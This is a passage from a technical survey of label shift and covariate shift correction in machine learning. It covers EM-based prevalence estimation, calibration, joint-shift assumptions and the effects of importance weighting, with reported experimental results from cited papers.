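They tested this in 2019 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 1,000 source images in which five of the ten digits were rare. The unweighted classifier was the most accurate when there were very few unlabelled target images. Partial weights (intermediate values of λ) did best with 10 to 500 images, and full weights did best above 1,000. In their wider experiments, the unweighted classifier sometimes beat both the regularized method and plain inversion. Sipka and colleagues similarly advised in 2021 against estimating the proportions at all from an extremely small target sample.

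### Estimating the proportions from the probabilities

The confusion matrix usually counts only which class the model chose. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. With the right proportions, the engineer could adjust every prediction, and with the right predictions, their average would give the proportions. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

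1. Set the target proportions equal to the source proportions.
2. Adjust the class probabilities of every target input to the current proportions.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target inputs, and take the averages as the new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

In the earlier shadow example, a third of the source patients were ill, the model predicts an 80% chance of illness for patients with the shadow and 10% for the rest, and 10.7% of the target patients have the shadow. The first round gives a prevalence of 17.5%, the covariate-shift answer, because it averages the model's unadjusted probabilities. The next rounds give 10.7%, 7.6% and 5.8%, and the estimates slowly approach 1%, the label-shift answer.

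Each round increases the likelihood of the target inputs. Leaving out a constant, its logarithm is

Σ_i log Σ_y w(y) · P_S(y | x_i)

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this function is concave. It therefore has no lower peaks where EM could get stuck, so EM reaches the highest value.

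### Why the likelihood method needs calibration

EM assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If the model that flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones is calibrated on a source that is half ill, it gives flagged patients a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.10, and EM finds the true prevalence of 10%. If the model is overconfident and gives 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its classifications are the same, so inverting the confusion matrix still gives 10%. But EM gives 17.3%, hardly better than the raw count of 18%, because a probability of 0.99 implies that almost no flags are false.

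Neural networks are often overconfident in this way. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The engineer chooses the number that best fits held-out labelled source data. Temperature scaling can make all the predictions less confident, but it often leaves some classes with too much probability on average and others with too little. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add a constant to each class's score, also fitted to the held-out data, and call the result bias-corrected temperature scaling.

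They compared the estimators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (both collections of small photographs), and retinal images from screening for diabetic eye disease. For each setting they ran 100 trials, resampling the test images to change the class proportions. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights for CIFAR-10 under the strongest shift, with 8,000 held-out source images and 8,000 target images. The two confusion-matrix methods here use average probabilities instead of hard classifications.

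| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.00795 | 0.00693 | 0.00022 |
| Confusion-matrix inversion | 0.00092 | 0.00091 | 0.00104 |
| Regularized inversion | 0.00090 | 0.00090 | 0.00093 |

Without calibration, EM had almost nine times the error of regularized inversion, but with bias-corrected scaling it had less than a quarter of regularized inversion's error. EM's advantage was much smaller under mild shifts, and regularized inversion was slightly better on CIFAR-100 with the mildest shift and the largest samples.

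Calibration also improved the final classifications. In the source data, 73% of the retinal images were healthy. When Alexandari and colleagues reduced this to 50% in the target, EM raised accuracy over the unadapted model by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with bias-corrected scaling. They did not retrain classifiers with the weights from the other two estimators, so their claim that calibrated EM is hard to beat is about how well it estimates the weights.

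EM can also go wrong when the source proportions in the formula don't match the model's average predictions. If 73% of the source images are healthy but the model gives "healthy" an average probability of 80%, EM will estimate a shift even when the target is identical to the source. Alexandari and colleagues avoid this by using the average prediction on held-out source data as the source proportion, instead of counting labels. On the retinal images, after ordinary temperature scaling, EM with counted labels lowered accuracy by about 65 points in one target and 92 in another. With average predictions, it raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.1 points. After bias-corrected scaling, the choice made no difference.

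### What the estimators have in common

Garg, Wu and colleagues explained in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) why EM gains so much from good calibration. A confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration. It gives all inputs with the same predicted class the true class frequencies among source examples with that prediction. These frequencies are accurate but coarse, since a film with a score of 0.55 and one with a score of 0.99 both count as flagged. When Garg and colleagues gave EM these frequencies instead of the model's calibrated probabilities, its error was about the same as inversion's. EM's advantage therefore comes from the finer probabilities rather than from maximizing a likelihood.

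They also proved that EM converges to the true weights if the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible, which is the same condition inversion needs. For finite samples, their error bound has two parts: one shrinks with the square root of the number of target inputs, and the other is proportional to the model's calibration error. Collecting more unlabelled target data reduces only the first.

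A finer calibration has more parameters to fit, and it can fail when the labelled data are unsuitable. In 2021, Sipka and colleagues tested models trained on very unequal classes. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy was 34.3% for the unadapted model, 34.6% with EM alone and 27.3% with EM after bias-corrected scaling. They suspect that the constants for each class overfitted errors on the held-out data. When they trained on equal classes and tested on unequal ones, the same calibration improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 63.8% for the unadapted model and 67.2% with EM alone to 69.2% with calibrated EM. These results qualify the claim by Saerens and colleagues in 2002 that the adjusted classifier always had the higher accuracy when the class proportions had changed.

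Calibrated EM was still the standard for comparison in 2026, when Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that depends less on exact probabilities because only the top label has to be right at each step. They first accept the model's most confident predictions and count the classes among them. The share of predictions they accept equals the model's lowest recall for any class on held-out data, where recall is the share of a class that the model identifies correctly. They then go through the remaining predictions from most to least confident, adjust each one to the current class counts, and add the resulting label to the counts. Finally, they adjust every prediction to the final class proportions.

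Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 simulated shifts at each strength. Under the strongest shift, with 2,500 held-out images and bias-corrected scaling for calibration, the mean squared error of the weights was 0.0021 for their method, 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for regularized inversion. Without calibration, regularized inversion did best, as it had in 2020. They tested on only one other dataset, MNIST, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to harder problems.

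### Better proportions and better decisions

Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate class proportions did not reliably improve the classifier. Under the strongest shift, adjusting the predictions raised accuracy slightly but substantially lowered the average recall across classes. Under weaker shifts, the change in accuracy was not significant. They conclude that current methods for adapting a classifier to new proportions are not consistently effective.

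The drop in recall follows from Bayes' rule. Average recall weights every class equally, however rare. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so a model trained on it already suits that measure. Adjusting to the target proportions makes the model favour common classes, which improves accuracy but lowers recall on rare ones. An engineer who cares about average recall should adjust to equal proportions, whatever the target's proportions are.

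In medicine it is usually better to keep the adjusted probability and choose the cut-off separately. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. The patient whose adjusted probability is 31% still gets treatment, and so does anyone whose original score was above 0.50. A doctor who applied the same 10% cut-off to the unadjusted scores would also treat patients who scored 0.11, whose true probability of illness is about 1.4%.

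### Why class proportions are an attractive thing to correct

The strongest statistical argument for this correction is that it requires estimating very few numbers. For k classes it needs k − 1, so two classes need only one, whether the input is a blood test or a large image. If the source data is balanced and the class weights are 0.2 and 1.8, 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 610, regardless of the number of inputs. The effective sample size was about 7 in the earlier example, which used input weights for 20 shifted inputs. Adjusting the outputs instead requires no weighting of the training data.

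The prevalence estimate does not need to be very precise either. In the example with 18% of patients flagged, a target sample of 1,000 patients gives the 10% prevalence a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, if the model's error rates are known accurately. An estimate two standard errors too low or too high would put the patient's probability at 23% or 37% instead of 31%. Both are much closer to 31% than the 80% that the unadapted model gives.

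Adjusting the outputs also takes little compute, only one multiplication per class and a division, and it works on a model that the engineer cannot retrain. When the proportions change again, the engineer only has to change the ratios.

The assumption is most plausible when the label causes the input. Lipton and colleagues give diagnosis as their motivating case, because diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak changes how many people have the disease but not the symptoms it causes, so P(X | Y) can stay the same while P(Y) changes.

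In some studies, label shift results from how researchers collected the data. Saerens and colleagues mention case-control studies, which recruit people with and without a disease separately. Researchers might recruit equal numbers of each, even if the disease affects one person in a hundred. If each group is representative of its counterpart in the target population, P(X | Y) is the same in both populations and only the class proportions differ. Using the model without adjustment then means treating the 50% prevalence, which the researchers chose for convenience, as the prevalence in the target population.

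Nearly all the experiments above created the shift by resampling a dataset by class, so they compare estimators where label shift holds. Sipka and colleagues also ran two tests on shifts they had not constructed. Adjusting a classifier trained on labelled pictures from the web raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 57.1% to 58.2%. For a classifier of 10,000 plant species, calibrated EM raised accuracy from 38.0% to 41.4% on a test set of 2,072 images. These modest gains suggest that the adjustment can help even when label shift probably holds only approximately.

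Diagnosis does not always fit the assumption either. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that symptoms may depend on a patient's city and living conditions as well as on the disease. If those conditions differ between source and target, P(X | Y) changes too. If the engineer has recorded the city and living conditions, it may be enough to assume label shift among patients who live in similar conditions.

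## The case for letting inputs and labels shift together

Several assumptions are weaker than pure label shift, such as assuming label shift only among patients in similar living conditions. Researchers who favour them argue that two populations seldom differ only in their inputs or only in their class proportions, so a correction should assume that less stays the same. Each of these assumptions still requires something to stay the same, and extra information is needed to single out one correction.

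| Assumption | What may change | What must stay the same | What determines the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability shift | Class proportions, differently for different values of some chosen features | The other features, given the class and the chosen features | Choosing the right features |
| Sparse joint shift | The class and a few unknown features, jointly | The other features, given the class and those few | A small number of changed features |
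| Location-scale shift | Class proportions, and the position and spread of the inputs in each class | The shape of each class's distribution | Classes with different shapes |
| Generalised label shift | Class proportions, and the raw inputs within a class | Some representation of the inputs, within each class | Finding that representation without target labels |
| Factorizable joint shift | Inputs and labels, each through its own weight | The ratio between any two patients' odds of illness | An added constraint |
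| Latent subgroup shift | The sizes of hidden groups | Everything within a group | Extra variables in the source data |

### Prevalence that changes differently by group

Suppose that an illness becomes more common among older patients and rarer among younger ones, while its symptoms at each age stay the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, call this conditional probability shift. Let Z be the features that define the groups (here, age) and X the remaining features. P(Y | Z) may change, but P(X | Y, Z) must not. Bayes' rule then gives the familiar label-shift adjustment, with class proportions taken within each group:

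P_T(y | x, z) ∝ P_S(y | x, z) · P_T(y | z) / P_S(y | z)

In their example, the prevalence falls from 20% to 10% in patients aged 40 or under and rises from 40% to 50% in those over 40. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall prevalence stays at 30%, so adjusting to the true overall proportions would change nothing. If the source model gives a patient a 60% probability of illness, adjusting by the ratios for the patient's age group raises it to 69% for an older patient and lowers it to 40% for a younger one.

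Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate the target's P(Y | Z) with EM, using a logistic regression of the class on Z. With only two age groups, this is the same as running label-shift EM separately in each. They tested it on intensive-care records, which they resampled so that 10% of source patients had chronic lung disease, regardless of age. In the target, 10% of younger patients and 80% of those over 60 had it. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.524 for the unadapted model, 0.635 with label-shift EM and 0.842 with their method. As in most of the label-shift experiments, the resampling guaranteed that the assumption held.

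An engineer may not know which features to condition on. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) assumes only that there are few of them, an assumption it calls sparse joint shift. In its example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Departures rise in some states and fall in others, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given the state and the outcome.

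Two different sets of changed features might explain the same target inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that only one joint distribution fits if the features outside both sets have linearly independent distributions across the classes, so that no class looks like a weighted mixture of the others. The shift must be sparse, because if more than half the features could change, two candidate sets could cover all of them and leave none to compare. Chen and colleagues use the result to estimate a model's target performance. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk used the same weights to correct predictions in the lung-disease test and obtained a balanced accuracy of 0.774.

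### Inputs that change within a class

A new scanner may alter the films of both ill and healthy patients, and conditioning on age does not correct for that. Kun Zhang and colleagues addressed such changes in their 2013 work on target and conditional shift. In the location-scale version, the class proportions may change and the inputs in each class may move and stretch, but each class's distribution keeps its shape. The correction estimates the proportions, moves and stretches that make the source inputs match the target inputs.

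An invented example shows why the shapes of the class distributions matter. A blood measurement follows a normal distribution in each class, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 4 for ill ones, with the same spread. In the target data, 90% of patients form a group around 1 and 10% a group around 5. Two explanations fit. The more obvious one is that a new instrument adds 1 to every measurement and 10% of patients are ill. The other is that the healthy patients' measurements moved up by 5 and the ill patients' moved down by 3, in which case 90% are ill. Location-scale shift allows both, because any normal distribution can be moved and stretched into another. A penalty on large moves would select the first explanation, even though the data fit both equally well.

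Generalised label shift requires the distribution within each class to be the same in both populations for a representation that a network computes from the input, rather than for the input itself. In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) take this definition from work published in 2020. The raw images may differ, as drawings and photographs of a bus do, as long as the network finds features they share.

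A popular alternative, marginal alignment, trains the network to match the overall distributions of source and target representations, ignoring the classes. This goes wrong when class proportions differ. Suppose 60% of source patients are ill, compared with 40% of target patients. If the network aligns ill with ill and healthy with healthy, the overall distributions still differ. Forcing them to match pushes the representations of some healthy target patients onto those of ill source patients. Luo and Ren prove that when class proportions differ, no representation can match both overall and within each class unless it loses some ability to tell the classes apart.

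Generalised label shift therefore combines alignment within classes with class weights. For a loss that never exceeds M, Luo and Ren bound the difference between weighted source risk and target risk by

2M · (difference in class proportions after weighting + average difference in representations within a class)

where both differences are total variation distances, which run from 0 to 1. If both are zero, the weighted source risk equals the target risk.

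Measuring the second difference requires target labels. Luo and Ren first train the network on source data alone for 40 passes, then use its predictions in place of those labels. They then alternate between estimating the class weights by inverting the confusion matrix and training the network to align each class. When they skipped the initial training, accuracy was significantly lower. If the predictions are wrong, the network can align healthy target patients with ill source patients, and the measured difference will still fall.

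Luo and Ren compared four corrections on VisDA-2017, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. They created label shift by keeping between 10% and 90% of the source images in half the classes. These are the average accuracies over the nine settings:

| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marginal alignment | 57.4% |
| Class weights only | 57.5% |
| Alignment within classes | 69.9% |
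| Alignment within classes plus class weights | 71.4% |

(The caption above these results names another dataset, Office-Home, but the figures agree with the paper's other VisDA results.) In a separate comparison, an unadapted network scored 49.0% on the version that kept 30% of the images. Most of the advantage over marginal alignment came from aligning the classes, and the weights added only 1.5 points. This is plausible because synthetic and real images differ greatly within each class. On Office-Home, the weights raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 65.9%. Class weights also helped the adversarial alignment methods in the same study.

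### Separate weights for inputs and labels

Factorizable joint shift combines the two standard shifts directly. It assumes that the ratio of target to source probability splits into a weight for the input and a weight for the label:

P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = a(x) · b(y)

The shift is label shift if a(x) is constant and covariate shift if b(y) is constant. Tasche (2026) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that any shift of this form is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For instance, pneumonia might become rarer, and the hospital might then start to X-ray only patients with a cough. With two classes, the assumption means that every patient's odds of illness change by the same factor.

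The unlabelled inputs cannot determine that factor. In the earlier shadow example, a factor of 1 is covariate shift and implies 1,749 ill patients in 10,000, while a factor of about 0.02 is label shift and implies 100. A factor of ¼ lowers the probability of illness from 80% to 50% with the shadow and from 10% to 2.7% without it, which implies 776 ill patients. All three factors fit the films perfectly, because a(x) can be chosen to match whatever number of shadows the engineer observed.

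Tasche therefore adds a constraint: within each class, the input weight must average 1 over the source. This makes the label weight b(y) the ratio of class proportions. His procedure first estimates b(y) with a general form of EM, then uses a(x) to account for any remaining mismatch in the inputs, although an exact fit does not always exist. The second step doesn't change P(Y | X), so the final predictions are the same as those of label-shift EM. The constrained version gives a reason to use label-shift predictions when label shift does not fully explain the inputs, but it doesn't improve those predictions.

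### A hidden group that changes in size

Sometimes the shift comes from a group that nobody recorded. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study hospitals whose patients differ in ways such as income. Only the distribution of the hidden group U, P(U), changes between source and target, and every relationship within a group stays the same. But inputs and labels can both depend on the group, so P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can both change.

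In an invented town, some patients are former miners with old scars on their lungs. Among the other patients, 30% have a shadow on their chest X-ray, and 80% of those are ill. Among the miners, 60% have a shadow, but only 20% of those are ill. In both groups, 10% of patients without a shadow are ill. Miners make up 10% of the source and 90% of the target.

| Probability of illness | With shadow | Without shadow |
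|---|---|---|
| True value in the target | 23% | 10% |
| Unadapted model | 69% | 10% |
| After covariate-shift correction | 69% | 10% |
| After label-shift correction | 92% | 36% |

Reweighting by inputs leaves the model unchanged here, because the model already fits the source exactly. The label-shift correction makes the predicted probabilities less accurate, because it attributes the extra shadows to illness and estimates prevalence at 68% when it is actually 17.5%.

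Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error that each correction makes even with unlimited data. If an engineer assumes covariate shift, the error for an input x is

Σ_u P(y | x, u) · [P_S(u | x) − P_T(u | x)]

If the engineer assumes label shift, it is

[P_S(x) / P_T(x)] · Σ_u P(y | x, u) · P_S(u | x) · [P_T(y) / P_S(y) − P_T(u) / P_S(u)]

Their conclusion that both errors vanish only when there is no shift is too strong. For label shift, their proof shows that the terms in the second bracket cannot all be zero if the group sizes have changed. But an error is a sum over groups, so positive and negative terms can cancel. In the miners example, the covariate-shift error is zero for patients without a shadow, because their probability of illness is the same in both groups.

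With two groups, the covariate-shift error is the difference between the groups' probabilities of illness given x, multiplied by the change in the probability of belonging to the first group given x. The error is zero when either factor is zero, and the second factor is zero if the input reveals the group with certainty. According to the paper's simulation section, P(Y | X) does not change if the input perfectly reveals the group or the label. With three or more groups, changes in their shares can also offset one another.

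The label-shift error vanishes if the group affects how common the illness is but not how ill or healthy patients look on film, because P(X | Y) is then the same in both populations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rule out this case as a general pattern by assuming that the data contain no independences beyond those in their causal diagram. Cancellation is still possible at particular inputs, so a hidden-group shift typically causes these errors, but not necessarily for every patient.

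If the source records include the group, the remedy resembles a label-shift correction:

P_T(y | x) ∝ Σ_u P_S(y | x, u) · P_S(u | x) · P_T(u) / P_S(u)

In the town, 57% of target patients have a shadow. The rate is 60% for miners and 30% for other patients, so miners must make up 90% of the target, and the formula returns the correct 23% and 10%. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method that treats each combination of class and group as its own label and runs calibrated EM on the combinations. The method also allows the prevalence within a group to change.

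### What it takes to recover the hidden group

When the group is missing from the source records too, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need two other variables there. A proxy is a noisy sign of the group, such as a patient's region as a sign of income. A concept is an intermediate finding, such as a doctor's summary of an infection, which must carry all the influence of the input on the label within a group. The target still needs only inputs. For discrete variables, the correction has four steps:

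1. Choose one value of the concept and one label. Tabulate how often each input occurs with each proxy value, first for all source patients with that concept value and then only for those who also have the label.
2. Compare the two tables. In each group, restricting to the label scales that group's contribution by its own probability of the label. An eigendecomposition (which finds the directions that a matrix only stretches) separates the contributions and gives the distribution of the proxy in each group.
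3. Use that distribution to work out how likely each group is for a given input, and then find the group sizes that reproduce the target inputs.
4. Apply the adjustment formula. The groups have no names at this stage, but the formula sums over all of them, so their order does not matter.

Step 2 fails if two groups have the same probability of the label at the chosen concept value. The inputs and the proxy must also each have at least as many categories as there are groups.

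Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 on simulated data, choosing settings that would make the unadapted model fail. One of two groups made up 10% of the source data and 90% of the target data. For continuous data, they replaced the eigendecomposition with a neural network designed to satisfy the same independences. The table gives the average AUC over ten training runs.

| Model | AUC on the target |
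|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weighting with the true proportions | 0.685 |
| Label-shift weighting with estimated proportions | 0.679 |
| Concept-and-proxy network | 0.813 |
| Adjustment with the group known in the source | 0.917 |
| Trained on target labels | 0.919 |

Covariate-shift weighting ranked patients worse than chance. The unadapted and weighted models are meant to estimate the same P(Y | X), so extreme weights probably explain much of the difference in their performance. Knowing the group recovered nearly all of the gain that target labels would have provided, while using the concept and proxy recovered a little over half. A similar network without the required structure scored 0.673, slightly below the unadapted model.

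### Whether assuming less is safer

A weaker assumption that includes label shift as a special case holds whenever label shift does. It can still lead to a worse model, because it requires estimating more quantities. In the earlier example with 18% of patients flagged, the prevalence estimated from 1,000 target patients had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the engineer divides those patients into 20 groups of 50, the standard error in each group is about 6.8 points, even if every group has the same prevalence and the engineer knows the error rates exactly. If the prevalence changed equally in every group, estimating it separately for each one adds noise without any benefit.

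Some of these methods did worse than no correction in their own field's experiments. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested an earlier method that allows inputs and labels to shift together. When 20% of source patients and 90% of older target patients had lung disease, its balanced accuracy was 0.546, compared with 0.582 for the unadapted model, although its results varied by about 0.05. In simulations by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the continuous version of the eigendecomposition also did worse than the unadapted model when the proxy was very noisy.

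The weaker assumptions can also be false. If a new scanner alters the films at every age, conditioning on age does not keep P(X | Y, Z) constant, and the correction wrongly treats the change as a sign of illness. Sun and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help when the inputs change in ways that the classes and recorded groups do not capture. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that an engineer typically cannot test their assumptions about the concept and the proxy, because the group is hidden. Some shifts provably cannot be identified, which limits how well anyone can choose among these assumptions from unlabelled data alone.

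The case for assuming less is therefore strongest when an engineer has recorded the feature along which prevalence changed and has enough target patients in each group. It is much weaker when the method must infer the feature, the representation or the group. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues hope their results will encourage hospitals to collect concepts and proxies deliberately, and their simulation suggests that recording the group would help even more.

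## The case for leaving the model unchanged

Every correction described so far estimates something from the target data, such as importance weights, class proportions or the sizes of hidden groups, and each estimate can be wrong. Leaving the model unchanged avoids this risk because it requires no new estimates. Researchers who would make this the default also argue that, under covariate shift, a flexible enough model already learns the right function from source data, so importance weights mainly add variance. They also argue that weighting the training examples may hardly change what a large neural network learns.

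### Flexible models under covariate shift

Ge and colleagues say in their title that maximum likelihood estimation "is all you need" when the model is well specified. Their unweighted fit uses no target data but can withstand a large shift.

Suppose the true relation is a straight line, and the mean of a normally distributed input moves by three standard deviations. Importance weighting would reduce 1,000 source examples to an effective sample size below 1. Without weighting, the same examples would be worth about 180 labelled target examples, according to the formula from Ge and colleagues. The fitted line stays accurate so far from most of the source data only because the true relation is still a straight line there.

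That theory covers models with a fixed number of parameters. Kernel ridge regression is more flexible. It chooses the function f that minimizes

average squared error on the source + λ · ‖f‖²

where the norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that vary sharply, and λ sets how strongly the method smooths. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied this method without weights. They assumed that the true function f* belongs to the model's class and that no importance weight exceeds some number B. With high probability, the squared error on the target is then at most

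4λB · ‖f*‖² + 80σ²B · (log n / n) · Σ_j μ_j / (μ_j + λB)

σ² measures the noise, and the numbers μ_j describe how rich the class is. The first term is bias from smoothing and the second is variance. If μ_j falls as 1/j², the best λ gives an error of order (σ²B · log n / n)^(2/3). Apart from the logarithm, this error depends on B and n only through the ratio B/n, so a shift with a largest weight of 10 raises the error about as much as losing nine tenths of the source data. Ma and colleagues also proved that for some shifts of this size, no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, even when given the exact weights.

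Leaving the examples unweighted is not quite the same as leaving the model unchanged, however. In this result the best λ shrinks as B grows. If μ_j falls as 1/j² and B is 8, λ should be half what it would be without a shift. The bias term is then four times its no-shift value, compared with eight times if the engineer keeps the old λ. An engineer who tunes λ on source validation data will tend to smooth too much for the target. (For models with a fixed number of parameters, the recommended λ does not depend on B.)

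Such details can matter a lot, as a variant of the method shows. Instead of penalizing the norm, the variant fits the source as well as possible among functions whose norm is at most a fixed limit. Without a shift, the two versions are equally good. Under covariate shift, Ma and colleagues found problems on which the constrained version's error is at least of order B³/n². If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), that error stays above a positive constant, while the penalized version's error still shrinks towards zero.

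Ma and colleagues' proof for the unweighted fit does not work when the weights have no upper limit but their expected square, V², is finite. In that case, they weight the examples and cap the weights at √(nV²).

### What the weights can and cannot change

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, analysed kernel ridge regression with any choice of weights, including none. Their convergence rates depend on r, which lies between ½ and 1 and is higher for smoother functions, and s, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for richer function classes. The last column of the table gives the amount of data needed to halve the root-mean-square error on the target distribution when r = s = ½.

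| Weights used in training | Condition | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | Weights have an upper limit | n^(−r/(2r+s)) | 8 times |
| True weights | No upper limit, but all moments finite | n^(−r/(2r+1)) | 16 times |
| True weights, capped | No upper limit, but all moments finite | Almost n^(−r/(2r+s)) | Just over 8 times |
| None | Weights have an upper limit and the model is correct | n^(−r/(2r+s)) | 8 times |

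In the last row, r and s describe the problem under the source distribution, and the bound also contains a factor √G, where G can be the largest importance weight. The weighted and unweighted fits can therefore converge at the same rate when the weights have an upper limit. The theorem shows that a correct model doesn't need weights, but it doesn't show that weights always do harm.

For a misspecified model, the bound for arbitrary weights has another term:

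‖f′ − f_T‖

This is the distance, measured on the target, between f′, the function that the chosen weights lead to, and the best function in the class for the target. Without weights, f′ is the best function in the class for the source. More data does not reduce the distance. Gogolashvili and colleagues extend Shimodaira's result for parametric models to kernel methods and conclude that a misspecified model may need the weights even when it is highly flexible.

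Their simulations illustrate the difference. The source inputs had mean 0 and variance 0.5, while the target inputs had mean 1.5 and variance 0.3. This gives an effective sample size of about 4% of the source data, so weighting should add a lot of variance. With a smooth true function and a Gaussian kernel, the unweighted fit was only slightly better. When the true function was nearly a step, the weighted fit was better. Weighting also clearly helped when the model was a straight line, because the unweighted line fitted the source data but predicted the target badly.

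The step result is some evidence against the claim that flexible models need no correction. With enough data, a Gaussian kernel can approximate a step arbitrarily closely, so the permanent bias in the theorem does not explain the gain from weighting. With limited data, even a very flexible model cannot be accurate everywhere, and the weights affect where it is accurate.

### Why weights fade in neural networks

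Large networks can often classify every training example correctly, which seems to leave no errors for importance weights to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this by training convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and counted how many test images each network classified as dogs.

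Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this count. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to it for most of the ratios. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. Each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes random variation and so raises the agreement somewhat, but the weights had still hardly changed what the networks learned.

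Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, since the network could still fit the flipped labels. A BERT language model trained to recognize paraphrases behaved the same way.

An invented example with two patients shows the mechanism. A healthy patient has a blood measurement of 0 and an ill one has 10. The model's score is a(x − b), where b is the boundary between the classes and a is the steepness. The margin m is the score for the ill patient and minus the score for the healthy one, so a positive margin means a correct classification. The loss is e^(−m), and the ill patient has a weight of 256. For a given steepness, the best boundary is

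b = 5 − ln(256) / (2a)

At a = 1 the boundary is 2.2, well below the midpoint, so the model calls patients ill at much lower values. But when both patients are on the correct side of the boundary, a steeper score always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing a. At a = 10 the boundary is 4.7, and at a = 100 it is 4.97. It approaches the midpoint, where it would have been without weights.

The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that linear models trained by gradient descent on separable data approach this boundary whatever the weights. After t training steps, the remaining difference in direction is at most of the order

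(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t)

where γ is the margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and D measures how far the weights are from the importance that the maximum-margin solution itself gives each example. Because t enters through its logarithm, halving this bound after 1,000 steps takes 1,000,000 steps.

The slow convergence weakens the argument in practice. Engineers typically train BERT on a new task for three or four passes, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the most strongly weighted models stabilized. An engineer who stops at the usual point may therefore still see a considerable effect from the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and also found that the effect was strong at first and then disappeared.

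### How to make the weights last

Some changes to training preserve the effect. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters and so limits the steepness. If it held a at 1 in the two-patient example, the boundary would stay at 2.2. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of the effect in a residual network, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain exactly why.

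They don't regard the penalty as a satisfactory remedy. The importance weights are supposed to determine the size of the correction, but the size now also depends on the penalty, which engineers usually choose for other reasons. There is no obvious rule for choosing a penalty that gives the right correction.

The proof by Xu and colleagues requires a loss that falls exponentially as the margin grows, as the usual losses for classification do. With a loss of 1/m instead, the best boundary in the two-patient example satisfies (10 − b)/b = √256 = 16, so b is 0.59 at any steepness. The weights then have a permanent effect, which is useful only if they are right.

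Weights also keep their influence when the model cannot separate the classes, for example when two patients have identical measurements but different diagnoses. Xu and colleagues showed that in such cases the weights determine part of a linear model's final solution, however long training lasts.

The fading effect of weighting is a weak argument for leaving a model unadapted. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, which corrects for label shift. In a test with ten classes, the weights improved accuracy on the shifted target early in training, but the gain later faded. The class proportions still differed, so the network still needed a correction, which an engineer could make by adjusting the output probabilities instead. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples from one class changed the predictions when weighting did not, and they suggest removing examples as an alternative for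 large datasets.

### How a small flaw becomes a large error

Ge and colleagues argue that large models are approximately correct, and Gogolashvili and colleagues similarly suggest that extra capacity brings a misspecified model close to a correct one. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that an approximately correct model may not be enough. The paper assumes that the average label for each input is the same in both populations, that no importance weight exceeds C, and that some function in the model's class is within ε of the truth at every input.

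Ordinary least squares chooses the function with the lowest squared error on the source. Its squared error on the target, leaving out the noise in the labels, is at most of the order

C · ε² + C · log(N/δ) / n

where N is the number of functions in the class and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The second term shrinks as the source sample grows. The first does not, although the class contains a function whose target error is no more than ε². Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

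In an invented example, 4% of source patients have a rare condition, but all patients at the target clinic have it, so C is 25. The class contains only two functions. Function A is off by 0.10 for everyone. Function B is exactly right for patients without the condition and off by 0.49 for those with it.

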